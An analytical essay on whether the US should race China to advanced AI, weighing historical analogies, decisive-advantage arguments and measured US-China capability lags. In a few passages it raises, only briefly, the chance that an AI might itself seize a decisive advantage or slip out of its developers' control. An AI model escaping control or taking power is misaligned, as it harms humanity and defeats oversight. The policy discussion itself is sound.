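The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its strictest duties for ordinary businesses apply to "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Companies must, among other things, manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. The Act originally set deadlines of 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

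A month after the Act became law, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, published *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report for the Commission. He warned that Europe was falling behind in advanced technology and that complicated rules were holding its companies back. In July 2025 dozens of European chief executives, including those of ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. That November the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws.

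The AI part of the EU's Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Competitiveness was only one reason for the delay. The standards bodies were late with the technical standards that explain how to comply, so companies had a fair complaint about having to meet requirements that nobody had finished writing. A government with no interest in racing might have agreed to a delay for that reason.

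The delay also has little to do with reaching the frontier. A rule about recruitment software does not stop Mistral from training a larger model, and American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe get the same extra time. The better argument for the delay is that small European companies find compliance harder than Google does, and that hospitals and manufacturers will adopt AI sooner if the rules are simpler. European politicians can easily present this argument for wider use of AI as one about catching up with America and China.

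### The security dilemma

Countries can end up racing even if none of them wants to dominate the others. International relations scholars call the underlying problem the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. One state arms itself because it feels unsafe. Its neighbour can't be sure the weapons are only for defence, so it arms too, which gives the first state more reason to feel unsafe.

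Suppose two countries each value mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, racing together at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is better only if *p* is above one half. If each country puts the probability at 40 per cent, it expects 1.2 from restraint and 1.4 from racing, so both race and end up with 1 each.

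Each country here races only because it is too pessimistic about the other, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. Good information could stop the race, but once it has started, each country's behaviour confirms its rival's fears.

Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of AI often can't be told apart. Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, is very good at finding flaws in software. A government could use such a model to repair its own systems or to break into someone else's, and a satellite photograph of the data centre would look the same in both cases.

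*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), Edemilson Paraná's article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, describes a similar cycle in AI. American export controls push China to make its own chips, and China's progress then convinces people in Washington that they need tighter controls and faster development. The magazine has an interest in blaming American restrictions, and China was already worried about its chips in 2017, but the cycle doesn't depend on who started it.

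The theory of the security dilemma applies only to countries that would accept restraint if they trusted each other. If either government wants to dominate, its rival's fear is justified and reassurance would be dangerous. The published plans aren't enough to rule out that either government has this aim.

### The missile gap, 1958–61

The United States spent several years afraid that it was behind in a missile race it was winning. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A year later, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The columnist Joseph Alsop predicted 1,000 Soviet missiles against 70 American ones in 1961.

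John F. Kennedy, then a senator, took up the "missile gap" in August 1958 and used it in his campaign for president. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the gap easier to believe in by boasting in November 1959 that a single factory had produced 250 missiles in a year. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, but American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and he did not want to reveal what they had seen.

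American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was about four. The United States by then had several dozen intercontinental missiles, missiles on submarines and many more bombers than the Soviets, so the gap was in America's favour.

The build-up continued despite better information. Kennedy had already asked for more missiles, and the United States had deployed 1,000 new Minutemen by 1967. In October 1961 his administration announced that America was ahead. A year later Khrushchev was putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his weakness, according to many historians. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles of its own, a force that American fear of a large Soviet arsenal had helped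 to bring about.

Some of the most alarming estimates came from the US Air Force, which stood to receive the new missiles. AI companies also benefit from fear of China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the technology industry has used competition with China to argue for military partnerships, lighter regulation and export controls. It accepts that some of the people involved believe what they say, as many Air Force officers no doubt did.

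Anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, so a false claim about a released model should not last three years, the way the missile gap did. Secret models and a government's intention to build them are harder to check. A mistake like the missile gap is therefore more likely now to be about China's plans than about what its released models can do.

### The feared German bomb

The fear of a German atomic bomb was much more reasonable. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

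The Germans did start a nuclear programme that year. But in early 1942 the German army decided that the work was unlikely to affect the war, and in June the physicist Werner Heisenberg gave Albert Speer, the armaments minister, little reason to expect a bomb soon. The programme continued on a small scale, concentrating on a reactor that never achieved a sustained chain reaction. In August 1942, at about the time Germany stopped seriously trying to build a bomb, the American army set up the Manhattan Project to build one first. The project eventually cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak.

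Nobody in Washington could be sure of that. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos captured the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg, and its scientists concluded that Germany was not close to having a bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested their first bomb on 16 July and dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August.

People who think America must race in AI can fairly cite its 1942 decision to pursue an atomic bomb. Even a 10 per cent chance of Hitler having the only bomb would have justified a very large effort, and the fact that Germany never came close does not show that the decision was wrong. By the end of 1944 that original reason had gone, and the case for continuing in the same way was weaker. The project by then had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan and strengthening America's position against the Soviet Union.

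Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. He later recalled hearing the project's head, General Leslie Groves, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to go home, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

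## The argument that the first country to advanced AI gains lasting dominance

People who argue for racing to advanced AI fear what an enemy would do with such power, much like the fear that led Rotblat to join the Manhattan Project. They often also hope that the first country to develop it will stay dominant permanently.

### The five premises

Supporters seldom set the argument out step by step. In full, it goes like this:

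1. Some country will reach AGI or superintelligence first. The technology is too valuable for everyone to give up, and if the democracies stopped, other countries would carry on.
2. The leader's advantage will last or grow. Recursive self-improvement may widen a lead of a few months before anyone can close it.
3. The leader can turn its advantage into military or economic dominance. It would have the equivalent of millions of tireless scientists and engineers to design weapons and run factories.
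4. The winner will control the systems it has built.
5. Dominance by one's own side is worth the cost of racing, because otherwise a rival will have the same power.

If all five premises are true, a country with a chance of winning should try to be first. Someone who gives each of the first four an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all four together about 41 per cent. A supporter can reply that this is high enough, given the stakes.

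The fifth premise combines two claims that Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates. One is that it would be good for the United States to have such power first, and the other is that racing is still America's best choice after other countries have reacted to it. The second claim is harder to defend, since America could finish ahead of China and still be worse off than if neither had raced.

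### From Bostrom to Aschenbrenner and Amodei

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defining it as enough technological and other advantages to achieve "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether an advantage is decisive depends on what rivals have, and that dominating them may be much harder than threatening to destroy them. By the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, but neither could dominate.

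Bostrom asked whether one project could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, and he worried that the AI itself might end up with the advantage. He was not urging countries to race, and his book favours international collaboration.

Bostrom's argument depended heavily on speed. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of his book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still produce only a modest fraction of the world's output if it became 10,000 times more productive. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could give a project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional. A country like the United States starts with far more than a billion dollars, so it would need a smaller jump.

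Bostrom has since explored ways to share the benefits of winning more widely. His 2025 working paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes AGI companies owned by shareholders from many countries, so that foreigners would also profit if an American company succeeded.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, turned the idea into an argument for national policy in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks superintelligence could find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons, and that a lead of a few months might suffice if AI improved itself quickly enough.

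Aschenbrenner also argues that China could win. It could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States and steal the algorithms from poorly guarded American companies. He has little hope for a treaty, since any signatory could gain a huge edge by secretly breaking it. Instead, he wants the United States to get clearly ahead and then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepts limits on dangerous technology.

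The argument soon reached the US government. In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner had founded an investment fund for AGI, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's predictions more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. This is a problem for the argument, which depends on what governments do as well as on how good the technology becomes.

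Dario Amodei's version, in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, relies on an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its own supply of chips and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries would do better by giving up the contest and joining the coalition. Amodei thought a temporary lead might be enough to achieve this, so he needed a weaker form of the second premise than Aschenbrenner did.

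Amodei still held most of this view in 2026. That June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was likely to become the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation, and that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He hoped the whole world would eventually join the coalition, including less naturally aligned countries that would meet its standards. He also put more weight on the danger from the winners, and wanted checks on both governments and AI companies.

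Amodei's company, Anthropic, would benefit from policies that hold back its Chinese competitors, and it argued in a May 2026 paper that democracies must lead in developing and using AI. His commercial interest is a reason to check his claims about China carefully, though he also asks for regulation that would let the government block his own products.

### A prize, a penalty and extra time

Writers give three arguments for racing and often combine them, although each depends on different premises. The first is that winning brings a prize. The second is that losing brings a penalty, even if winning brings nothing. The third is that a lead gives the leader time to make AI safe.

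| Premise | Winning brings a prize | Losing brings a penalty | A lead buys time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone gets there first | Yes | A rival could get well ahead, with or without a finish line | One's own side is ahead |
| 2. The lead lasts | Yes, or long enough to make it permanent | Long enough for the rival to do serious harm | Until the safety work is done |
| 3. The lead brings dominance | Yes | The rival could at least coerce or defeat others | No, but being overtaken must be dangerous |
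| 4. The winner has control | Yes | The rival controls its AI well enough to use it | No, since control is what the time is for |
| 5. Racing is worth it | The prize outweighs the cost | Defeat is worse than the cost | The extra safety outweighs the danger added by racing |

Radar shows how losing a technology race can hurt a country even if winning brings no lasting prize. In 1940, radar did not let Britain dominate Germany, which had good radar of its own. But without radar's early warning of German bombers, Britain might have lost the air battle over its own territory. Britain therefore had good reason to use radar, even though it could not win the war by itself.

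Prasad and Welch make this kind of case for AI. They point out that the Allies won the Second World War largely by outproducing their enemies, and that America's civilian industry, including its car factories, made this possible. If AI gave China a similar advantage in production, the United States might lose a war over Taiwan even if China were nowhere near world domination. Showing that no AI lead could be permanent would therefore refute Aschenbrenner's boldest claims but barely weaken Prasad and Welch's argument.

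The argument about time has different weaknesses. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader might need to stop for six months at a critical point to make its systems safer. It could do this and stay ahead if its lead was two years, but not if it was two months. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), wanted to create such a buffer by denying China chips, so that democracies could use the time to build AI more carefully. But if America's lead was only three to six months, as Bessent said in April 2026, a six-month stop would use up all of it.

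If a country uses six months of its lead to make its systems safe, it can't also use those six months to dominate other countries. It also has to be willing to slow down, and Trump's promise that America would not be "putting on brakes" suggests that his administration would rather keep its lead than use it for safety.

### Whose values would prevail

The strongest moral case for an American victory is that democracies can experiment and correct their mistakes, whether or not American values are right. Aschenbrenner writes that this is why he believes in democracy, since he does not know what the right values are. A dictator with superintelligence might end that process permanently, because robot police would never join a rebellion and AI could check every citizen for disloyalty.

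Amodei adds that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane people will be. Both men cite the Chinese Communist Party's surveillance and its repression of the Uyghurs. These are good evidence of what the party might do at home with better tools, but weaker evidence of what it would do abroad.

All this is a reason to keep China from dominating the world, but much less of a reason for the United States to dominate it. If nobody knows what the right values are, no single country should be able to overrule all the others. Mateusz notes that supporters of racing usually don't say who an American victory would be good for. When pressed, they may cite American, Western or democratic values, or humans in general, which are quite different. An Indian or a Brazilian could prefer American dominance to Chinese dominance and still much prefer a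 world with neither.

Mateusz warns that American dominance could also concentrate power in a small group of officials and AI developers. Amodei partly agrees. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party. He ranks AI companies fourth, and admits that this is awkward to say because he runs one.

An American victory would not necessarily free anyone in China. Under the deal Aschenbrenner proposes, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs, so the Communist Party could go on using AI to repress Chinese citizens. Amodei wants democracies to contain autocracies and limit such abuses. That would do more for people in China but also give their government more reason to resist.

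### How bad defeat would be

Losing could mean anything from buying Chinese software to living under Chinese rule. A simple calculation shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a country is certain that its rival will race. It rates both its present independence and winning at 100, so coming first brings no prize. It rates a catastrophe that destroys both countries at 0. If the country races, it has a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and otherwise an even chance of winning. If it holds back, the risk falls to 10 per cent, but otherwise it loses.

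Let *L* be the value of losing. Racing is then worth 0.8 × (50 + *L*/2), and holding back is worth 0.9*L*, so racing is better if *L* is below 80. If losing means subjugation and *L* is 10, racing is worth 44 and holding back 9. If losing means being a weaker but independent country and *L* is 90, racing is worth 76 and holding back 81.

The numbers are invented, but they show how two people who agree about the danger of AI can disagree about racing. A Lowy Institute article describes the extreme case as a "suicide region", where both governments know that the technology is unsafe but race anyway because they think losing would be worse. In the calculation, a country races even in a less extreme case, when *L* is 10 and it would rather lose than suffer the catastrophe.

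The calculation also assumes that the rival will race whatever happens. If the rival would hold back too, both countries could stay close to 100, better than any other result. China's intentions are therefore central to the disagreement. Mateusz says the Communist Party has not made clear whether it wants AI that could dominate the world, and that AI seems to be one of its many priorities. He also cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who found that the American commission gave no evidence for its claims about China's plans for AGI. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the party's intentions, but he expects it to make an extraordinary effort once it sees what AGI would do for national power.

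Either view could be right, and American policy may affect which one is. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma and so creating the danger he wants to avoid. Amodei recognizes that racing conflicts with safety. His best reply is that China would race anyway, but that is the point in dispute.

The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy is against America's own security interests. In a passage that Mateusz quotes, he calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. Losing the race would be no worse than winning it only if the winner could not control its AI, so his objection depends on the fourth premise.

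The race carries another risk even if the winner stays in control. Mateusz cites *The Manhattan Trap*, in which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the race also make it dangerous, partly because they give the trailing country a reason to strike first. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives to do so. He thinks a large American lead would make China negotiate, but China would have to believe it had already lost and could not stop the United States by force.

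### Whether a dominant democracy would hold back

The best precedent for restraint is America's monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, and in 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, although the Soviets rejected the terms. But as a speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* points out, those were the only years in which anyone dropped atomic bombs on an enemy. America was already at war with Japan, so the bombings don't show that the country would have started a war to keep its monopoly.

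America may also have held back because it could not have won easily. A participant in Grace's discussion suggested that it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of huge territories and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. If the second participant was right, the nuclear monopoly never gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, so the country never faced the temptation to use one.

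Bostrom thinks that people often hold back from using an advantage because they don't like to risk everything. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, he argues that many of the factors that restrain human governments would not restrain an artificial system. Some might not restrain a government with a decisive advantage either. If its AI could disarm a rival at little risk, caution would no longer be a reason to leave the rival alone. So the more fully the third premise holds, the less reassurance the years after 1945 offer about the fifth.

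Mateusz argues that the race would be pointless if the United States would never use its advantage to stop China from catching up, because it would then gain nothing lasting by being first. This is a good objection to racing for a prize. But a country that raced only to avoid defeat would be satisfied with a lead it never used, just as Britain did not need to conquer Germany with radar.

Democracies can also set limits on their own power in advance. Amodei suggests giving courts or a legal panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons and banning domestic use of fully autonomous ones. In June 2026 these were still proposals. The ban would protect Americans from their own government, but foreigners cannot vote in American elections and would have to rely mainly on treaties and America's willingness to keep them.

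## How long a lead in AI lasts

A dominant democracy would need to restrain itself only if its lead were large enough, and lasted long enough, to be abused. The length of a lead also limits how long the leader can slow down for safety. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

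### Leads in time and leads in capability

A lead in time is the number of months since the leader's AI was as good as the follower's is now. A lead in capability is how much better the leader's AI is today. The same number of months can mean a small or large difference in capability, depending on how fast the technology is improving.

Suppose we measure capability by the length of the task a model can finish, and that length doubles every four months. A model that is *t* months ahead can then finish tasks 2 to the power *t*/4 times as long, so a six-month lead means tasks about 2.8 times as long. If AI made research ten times as fast, six months would cover five years of progress at today's pace, and the tasks would be about 33,000 times as long.

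| Lead in time | Factor at today's pace | Factor if research is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 | 32 |
| 4 months | 2 | 1,024 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | about 33,000 |
| 8 months | 4 | about 1 million |

Progress may not stay exponential for that long, but the table shows how people can disagree about whether a six-month lead is trivial or decisive.

A lag in months also measures how long ago the leaders reached the follower's current level, not how long the follower will take to catch up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), scored 51 and matched an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier. The best American model, Claude Fable 5, had by then scored 60. Zhipu might need more or less than 3.4 months to get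 from 51 to 60, because the next improvement may be harder or easier than the last.

### The measured gaps

Most published figures compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures are a guide to how far China is behind, but only a rough one because some Chinese models, such as ByteDance's Doubao, are closed.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models lagged the world's best models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the older model. The average capability gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and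 GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. For 2023 to October 2025, Epoch had found an average lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, looked only at cyber skills. It estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months in 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched a model almost seven months older. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it used fewer simulated attacks than short tasks, and warns that open models may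 not repeat the big jumps that two American models made in April.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, though it appeared only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. The size of the gap depended heavily on the test. GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent to DeepSeek's 97 on one set of competition mathematics problems, but 78 to 44 on an unpublished test of rewriting software in a different programming language.

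The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raises the suspicion that CAISI has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's graph shows the gap between the US and China widening while the independent Artificial Analysis index shows it holding fairly steady. However, CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it is harder to accuse the agency of picking the ones that favoured America.

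Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives the smallest gap, with the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, and concludes that the gap "has effectively closed". According to Fortune (2026), the comparison uses scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, where the difference in points predicts how often each side wins, so a percentage gap means little. If the leader scores about 1,500, 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and people would prefer its answer about 56 per cent of the time. In May 2023 the gap was more than 300 points, which implies a preference of about 85 per cent. Chinese models have plainly become much more pleasant to use, but most people's questions are not hard enough to show which model would do better at hard tasks such as designing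 a chip.

Newer figures conflict on whether the lead is shrinking or growing. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence in which DeepSeek's new model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best. The gap had been 9 per cent in May. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills that October, and about seven months on a September test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture.

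Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American one scored 65. The article projects that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, though Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that put the Chinese models at a slight disadvantage.

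Part of the disagreement comes from release dates. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, after American companies released newer models (*As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, The Korea Times, 2026). A measurement from either month alone would have misrepresented the year.

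The size of the measured lead also depends on which models are compared. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly worse than the newest frontier models. In November, an Israeli security company found that a DeepSeek model discovered 93 per cent of the flaws planted in some web applications, more than any of five American models. But the American models were all from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, so the comparison didn't include Anthropic's.

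Tests that try to measure difficult work mostly show a lag of four to eight months. Graylin and The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* both use a shorter lag, two to three months, to argue that the American lead is disappearing. Even four to eight months is very short for a lead that is supposed to decide the future of the world.

### What public benchmarks miss

Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, sometimes at the expense of other skills. Epoch thinks companies making open-weight models do this more aggressively, since their models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, although it calls its data imperfect. It also points out an opposite bias, which is that people who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting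 companies that may run the models badly and make them look worse than they are.

No public benchmark can measure a model that its developer keeps private. Epoch's index leaves out models without enough public results, and companies may hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Epoch's data include a May 2026 Google DeepMind system for mathematicians that is unreleased and has no score.

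Suppose an American company finishes a model in January, uses it privately for five months and releases it in June. A Chinese company finishes an equally good one in August and releases it at once. Release dates would show a lag of two months, but the American company would have had the capability seven months earlier. China could have secret models too, but chips are scarcer there, and Chinese companies also need them for the models they already sell. The public figures are therefore more likely to understate America's lead than to exaggerate it.

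### How advances spread

Companies publish some of their best ideas. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a 2017 paper. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google, as Arbel and Tokson recount. Chinese developers usually publish detailed papers with their models, so American companies can learn from them as well.

When a company releases a model openly, others can use the model itself as well as the ideas behind it. DeepSeek built small versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek did so well. Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, based one of its own models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

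In distillation, a developer sends a leading model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In September 2026 three American agencies, including the FBI and the NSA, also accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation.

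Graylin replies that nearly all AI companies distil one another's models, and that a country producing more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers doesn't owe most of its progress to copying. Both sides could be right, since good researchers can also make good use of stolen answers. The leader can make distillation harder by detecting suspicious accounts and hiding its models' reasoning. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is now having difficulty. Because distillation needs a model to copy, it can help a follower stay close but not move ahead.

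When researchers change jobs, they take with them practical knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which promising ideas failed. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and had a competing model within about two years. Moves like this spread knowledge mostly within a country, so they do more to keep one American company from getting far ahead of the others than to help China.

Theft could transfer the most at once, since the thief would have the finished model. Arbel and Tokson consider AI companies easier targets than classified nuclear sites, and they know of at least one theft of data from a major developer. Despite strict secrecy around the atomic bomb, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. The Soviets still had to build reactors and obtain uranium. A country that stole a model would also need chips to run it, and it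 would not automatically learn how to build the next one.

### From o1 to R1 in four months

A follower can also learn just from seeing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected that extra computing before answering would help, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it would work on a large scale. OpenAI explained little about its method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek still released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Arbel and Tokson treat this as the most significant example of AI knowledge leaking, because o1's existence had answered the main question, which was whether the approach worked on a large scale.

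Suppose a laboratory has ten equally promising ideas, only one of which works, and each takes three months to test. Finding the one that works by testing them one at a time would take 16.5 months on average. If a competitor's product reveals the right idea, the laboratory needs only three months, even if the competitor publishes nothing.

DeepSeek then released much more than OpenAI had. It published R1's weights and described how it trained the model by rewarding correct answers to problems a computer could grade, such as those in mathematics and programming. Other developers could follow that method to build their own reasoning models.

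The four months are the time between two releases. DeepSeek had already shown an early reasoning model in November 2024, only two months after o1, so it had probably been working on the idea beforehand. OpenAI had also been working on reasoning long before it released anything, so the time between the two discoveries may have been longer.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it did not fully catch up with o1. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek's improved version from May 2025 scored 142.2, against 142.8 for the full o1, which OpenAI had released the previous December. By this measure, DeepSeek roughly matched the full o1 more than eight months after o1's preview came out. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, though they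 think newer Chinese models are good enough for much of the coding that made Anthropic rich.

Even eight months is quick compared with the more than a year that open-weight models took to match GPT-4, which owed much of its advantage to expensive training. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 shifted competition from computing power to algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate without the best chips. If so, the most impressive American breakthroughs may be the easiest to copy, provided they consist mainly of ideas.

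### Lithography, stealth and chip controls

Some technological leads last for decades. An extreme ultraviolet lithography machine hits tiny drops of molten tin with a laser tens of thousands of times a second, then directs the resulting light with some of the most precise mirrors ever made. A competitor gains little from knowing that the machine works, because it would still need suppliers for thousands of parts and engineers with years of experience making them work together.

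A technological lead can last decades even when the underlying theory is public, as it did with stealth aircraft. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published mathematics that American engineers later used to predict how aircraft reflect radar. America's F-117 entered service in 1983, and China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, in 2017. Publication spread the equations, but not the special materials, computer programs or experience needed to build such an aircraft.

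Arbel and Tokson think a lead in AI is harder to keep than a lead in lithography or stealth, because advances in AI spread easily, while the other two depend on factories and practical manufacturing knowledge. But AI also depends on factories, because it needs chips. Export controls on chips are an attempt to turn a lasting lead in chipmaking into one in AI.

The gap between American and Chinese chips is large. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform up to 25 times as many calculations per second as Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT when running a model. China can partly compensate by linking more chips together, but it would have to manufacture and power them all. Tom's Hardware also cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, has delayed new models because it can no longer rent enough foreign computing power.

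So far, less computing power has not meant a proportionately longer lag. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with roughly a seventh of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Yet CAISI, whose estimate of the lag is among the longest, found the two models about equally capable. DeepSeek largely made up for having fewer chips by using its eight extra months to find better methods or copy other people's.

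Graylin argues that denying chips to China does not preserve a lead. By his estimate, the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its chip controls. But the gap might have closed faster without the controls, and Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips abroad for most of that period. The stricter rental rules date only from November 2026, so the models that Chinese companies release in 2027 will be a better test of his argument. Graylin accepts that controls might gain useful time in a war.

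Chip controls make AI resemble lithography in one respect, because knowing how a model works is not enough to build it or run it at scale. A country could be only six months behind on benchmarks and still run far fewer AI workers. That shortage would matter more if AI workers were doing the research.

### Whether self-improvement would widen the lead

Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of a few months might be enough depends on recursive self-improvement. Suppose one country is six months behind another on the same path. If AI makes the leader's research ten times as fast, the leader makes five years' worth of progress at today's pace before the follower's research speeds up. The gap in capability becomes enormous even though the follower is still only six months behind.

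How long a lead lasts depends on whether the leader can keep advancing. If a leader six months ahead has to wait for new power stations and chip factories, the follower can reach the same obstacle six months later and catch up. Arbel and Tokson expect something like this. They argue that diminishing returns are normal in technology, and that each further improvement in a model requires multiplying the computing power by the same factor. They also think hardware and electricity will eventually set the limits, and China is good at building power stations.

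Research may not speed up tenfold. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of research work ten times as fast, but the remaining tenth, such as waiting for large experiments to finish, takes as long as before. Research would then go only about 5.3 times as fast, and six months would bring about two years and eight months of progress at today's pace. Even if AI did its nine-tenths instantly, research could go at most ten times as fast as it does today.

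The evidence from 2026 that AI is already speeding up its own development comes largely from developers. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have said their models are accelerating their research, but Chinese developers have said the same. All of them have products to sell, and writing code much faster doesn't necessarily speed up discoveries as much. If both countries get a similar boost at a similar time, the effect on the lead may be small.

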